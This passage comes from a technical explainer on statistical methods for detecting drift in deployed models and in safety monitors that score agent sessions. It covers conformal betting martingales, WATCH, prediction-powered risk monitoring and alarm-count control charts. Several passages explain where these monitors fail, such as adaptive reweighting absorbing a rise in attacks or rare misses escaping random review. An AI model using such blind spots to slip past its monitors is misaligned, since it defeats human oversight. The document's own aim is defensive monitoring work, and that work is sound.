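with ε = −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones, and 0 to sit out. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. Vovk and colleagues split the capital equally among the three bets and redistribute 1% of it at each step. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital of a fair game *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. With an alarm at 100, the chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 1%.

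During a long quiet period the gambler slowly loses money and must win it back before a later change can trigger the alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use two versions in which old losses don't delay the alarm. If Sₙ is the gambler's capital after n observations, the CUSUM version signals when Sₙ divided by its lowest earlier value reaches c, and the Shiryaev–Roberts version signals when the sum of Sₙ/Sᵢ over all earlier times i reaches c. Both replace the lifetime guarantee with an ARL of at least c.

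The test used models trained to predict the quality of white wine and then applied to red wine. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay based on signed prediction errors was 55 wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest. Using only the size of the errors raised those delays to 88 and 222. For one other model the delay was 720 wines, and at least a quarter of the runs never raised an alarm. In some runs the capital stopped growing because red wines had filled the comparison set and become "a new normal". Ranking against all past data absorbs a change into the baseline, as a self-starting chart does.

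Exchangeability is also a strict standard for live traffic. A weekday pattern violates it, so the capital could eventually grow without anything being wrong.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that it adapts to mild shifts and alarms on others. It runs two martingales, one of which uses only the inputs. When that martingale's capital passes a set level, the system starts training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and uses the result to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. From then on, the main martingale, which tracks prediction errors, gives more weight to baseline items that resemble current traffic. If the weights fully account for the shift, the p-values stay uniform and no alarm follows.

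When the main martingale signals, the other one helps diagnose the cause. If both have grown, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to correct. If only the main one has grown, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

The guarantee is again that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c, or an ARL of at least c for the Shiryaev–Roberts version. It rests on three assumptions:

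- The relation between inputs and correct answers is unchanged.
- The estimated weights are right.
- Each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding that their original theorem was false without it.

An alarm caused by badly estimated weights thus doesn't count as false, though someone would still spend a morning investigating it. Once adaptation starts, the software compares every new item with the same fixed set, so the p-values are no longer strictly independent. The effect should be small if the set is large.

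Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift into medical spending data after 500 of 3,000 test points. The standard martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals had become more reliable, while WATCH raised no alarm. On images with increasing brightness corruption, WATCH did not react to the mildest level, reacted to the middle level without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm at the most severe level. The image results are averages over only five runs.

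They also measured the delay in detecting harmful changes, against a method that tracks the error rate directly.

| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime guarantee | Error tracking, lifetime guarantee | WATCH, ARL guarantee | Error tracking, ARL guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the lifetime guarantee. Under the ARL guarantee it was modestly faster, except on the bike-sharing data, where it was no faster. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weighting helps by reducing needless alarms.

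WATCH is designed to adapt to shifts in the inputs without raising an alarm, which is a problem for a safety monitor. If attacks become ten times as common but the monitor scores each kind of session as accurately as before, only the inputs have shifted. The input martingale would register this shift, so the developer should treat its growth as a separate process alarm. WATCH also needs the correct answer for every item it scores, which for agent sessions means a reviewer's verdict.

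### A few labels and many predictions

Prediction-powered risk monitoring reduces the number of labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most of the data and use a few true labels to correct its mistakes. At each step the estimated error rate is

η · (average error on unlabelled items, by the model's labels) + average over labelled items of (true error − η · error by the model's label).

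If the labelling model is too harsh, the same bias appears in both parts and cancels. The estimate is right on average for any η fixed in advance or chosen from earlier data, however bad the labelling model is. A better model makes the estimate less noisy.

The alarm goes off when a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on the baseline error rate by more than a tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the baseline rate by more than that tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, including the effect of sampling error in the baseline. The labelled items must be a random sample of the traffic, but the method assumes nothing about how the traffic drifts.

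Monitoring without labels relies more on unverified assumptions. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. It assumes that drift doesn't make this stand-in falsely indicate errors much more often, which nobody can check without labels.

Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 model labels per step, with δ mostly set to a generous 25%. On images with growing noise, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 when using only the true labels, and the unlabelled method never raised one. On a question-answering language model, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the model labels and 530 with only the true labels. The model labels therefore shortened the delay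 by 20% on the images and 12% on the language model. A stronger labelling model helped more, with an alarm at step 450 for GPT-4.1 and 509 for a small open model.

The method is of limited use for a safety monitor because it tracks the average since launch, so it reacts slowly after a long normal period. If a monitor has a 1% false alarm rate for a year and then jumps to 2%, the average takes another year to reach 1.5%. Restarting the average every month would fix that, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

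Missed detections are also too rare for a small random sample to find reliably. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses a quarter of those, a reviewer who reads 20 random quiet sessions a day will find a miss about once every 2,000 days. The method is much better suited to false alarms and other common errors.

### Charting the monitor's own alarms

The process alarm that takes the least extra work tracks the daily count of item alarms, which every monitor already produces. Where harm is rare, about 99% of those alarms are false, so the count is almost a direct measure of the false alarm rate. A rise in the count means drift or real misuse.

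The standard tool is the np chart. With 2,000 sessions a day and a 1% alarm rate, the three-sigma limits are

20 ± 3√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99),

so the chart signals at 34 or more alarms, or at 6 or fewer. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because a drop in alarms can mean missed detections. If scores fell by half a standard deviation, leaving about five false alarms a day, the chart would signal on the first day with a probability of about 79%.

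Reviewing a sample of alarms then shows whether drift or misuse caused the rise. In the earlier example, where 2% of sessions became harmful, 60% of the 50 daily alarms were true. The chance that ten randomly chosen alarms would all be false is about one in 10,000. If drift had caused the rise, nearly all ten would be false. The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring alarms may not be typical.

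This chart's baseline is also estimated. The target is 20 alarms a day, but one developer in 20 has a threshold that produces 36 or more, and their chart would signal on most days even if nothing had changed since launch. The first 30 days of deployment give a better centre line. They would produce about 600 alarms, enough to estimate the daily average to within about 0.8 if sessions are independent. Even then, one chart in 20 would have an upper limit two alarms too low and would give a false signal about every four months instead of every 13 months. Weekly cycles and bursts of related sessions usually matter more than this estimation error, so the limits should reflect how much the counts vary from day to day.

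A chart that starts at launch can't detect a mismatch between evaluation and launch. The beta-binomial check described earlier is suited to detecting one because it accounts for the small baseline.

Daily counts work poorly when alarms are rare. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the running example would average one false alarm every five days. Nguyen and Wang point to charts that count items until the r-th failure. For r = 5, the average wait at the normal rate is 50,000 sessions, or 25 days, and the fifth alarm would arrive within about six days 1% of the time. If the rate rose tenfold, the average wait would fall to two and a half days.

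A Bernoulli CUSUM updates after every session. To detect a rise in the alarm rate from 1% to 2%, it adds 0.986 to a running total for each session with an alarm and subtracts 0.014 for each session without one. Like other CUSUMs, it accumulates any error in the estimated normal rate.

Every new threshold changes the normal number of alarms, so the chart needs a new baseline. A developer who updates the threshold monthly and takes 30 days to collect each baseline would never finish setting up the chart. If the monitor stores its scores, the developer can instead count how many of last month's sessions would have raised an alarm at the new threshold, and use those counts as the baseline from the first day.
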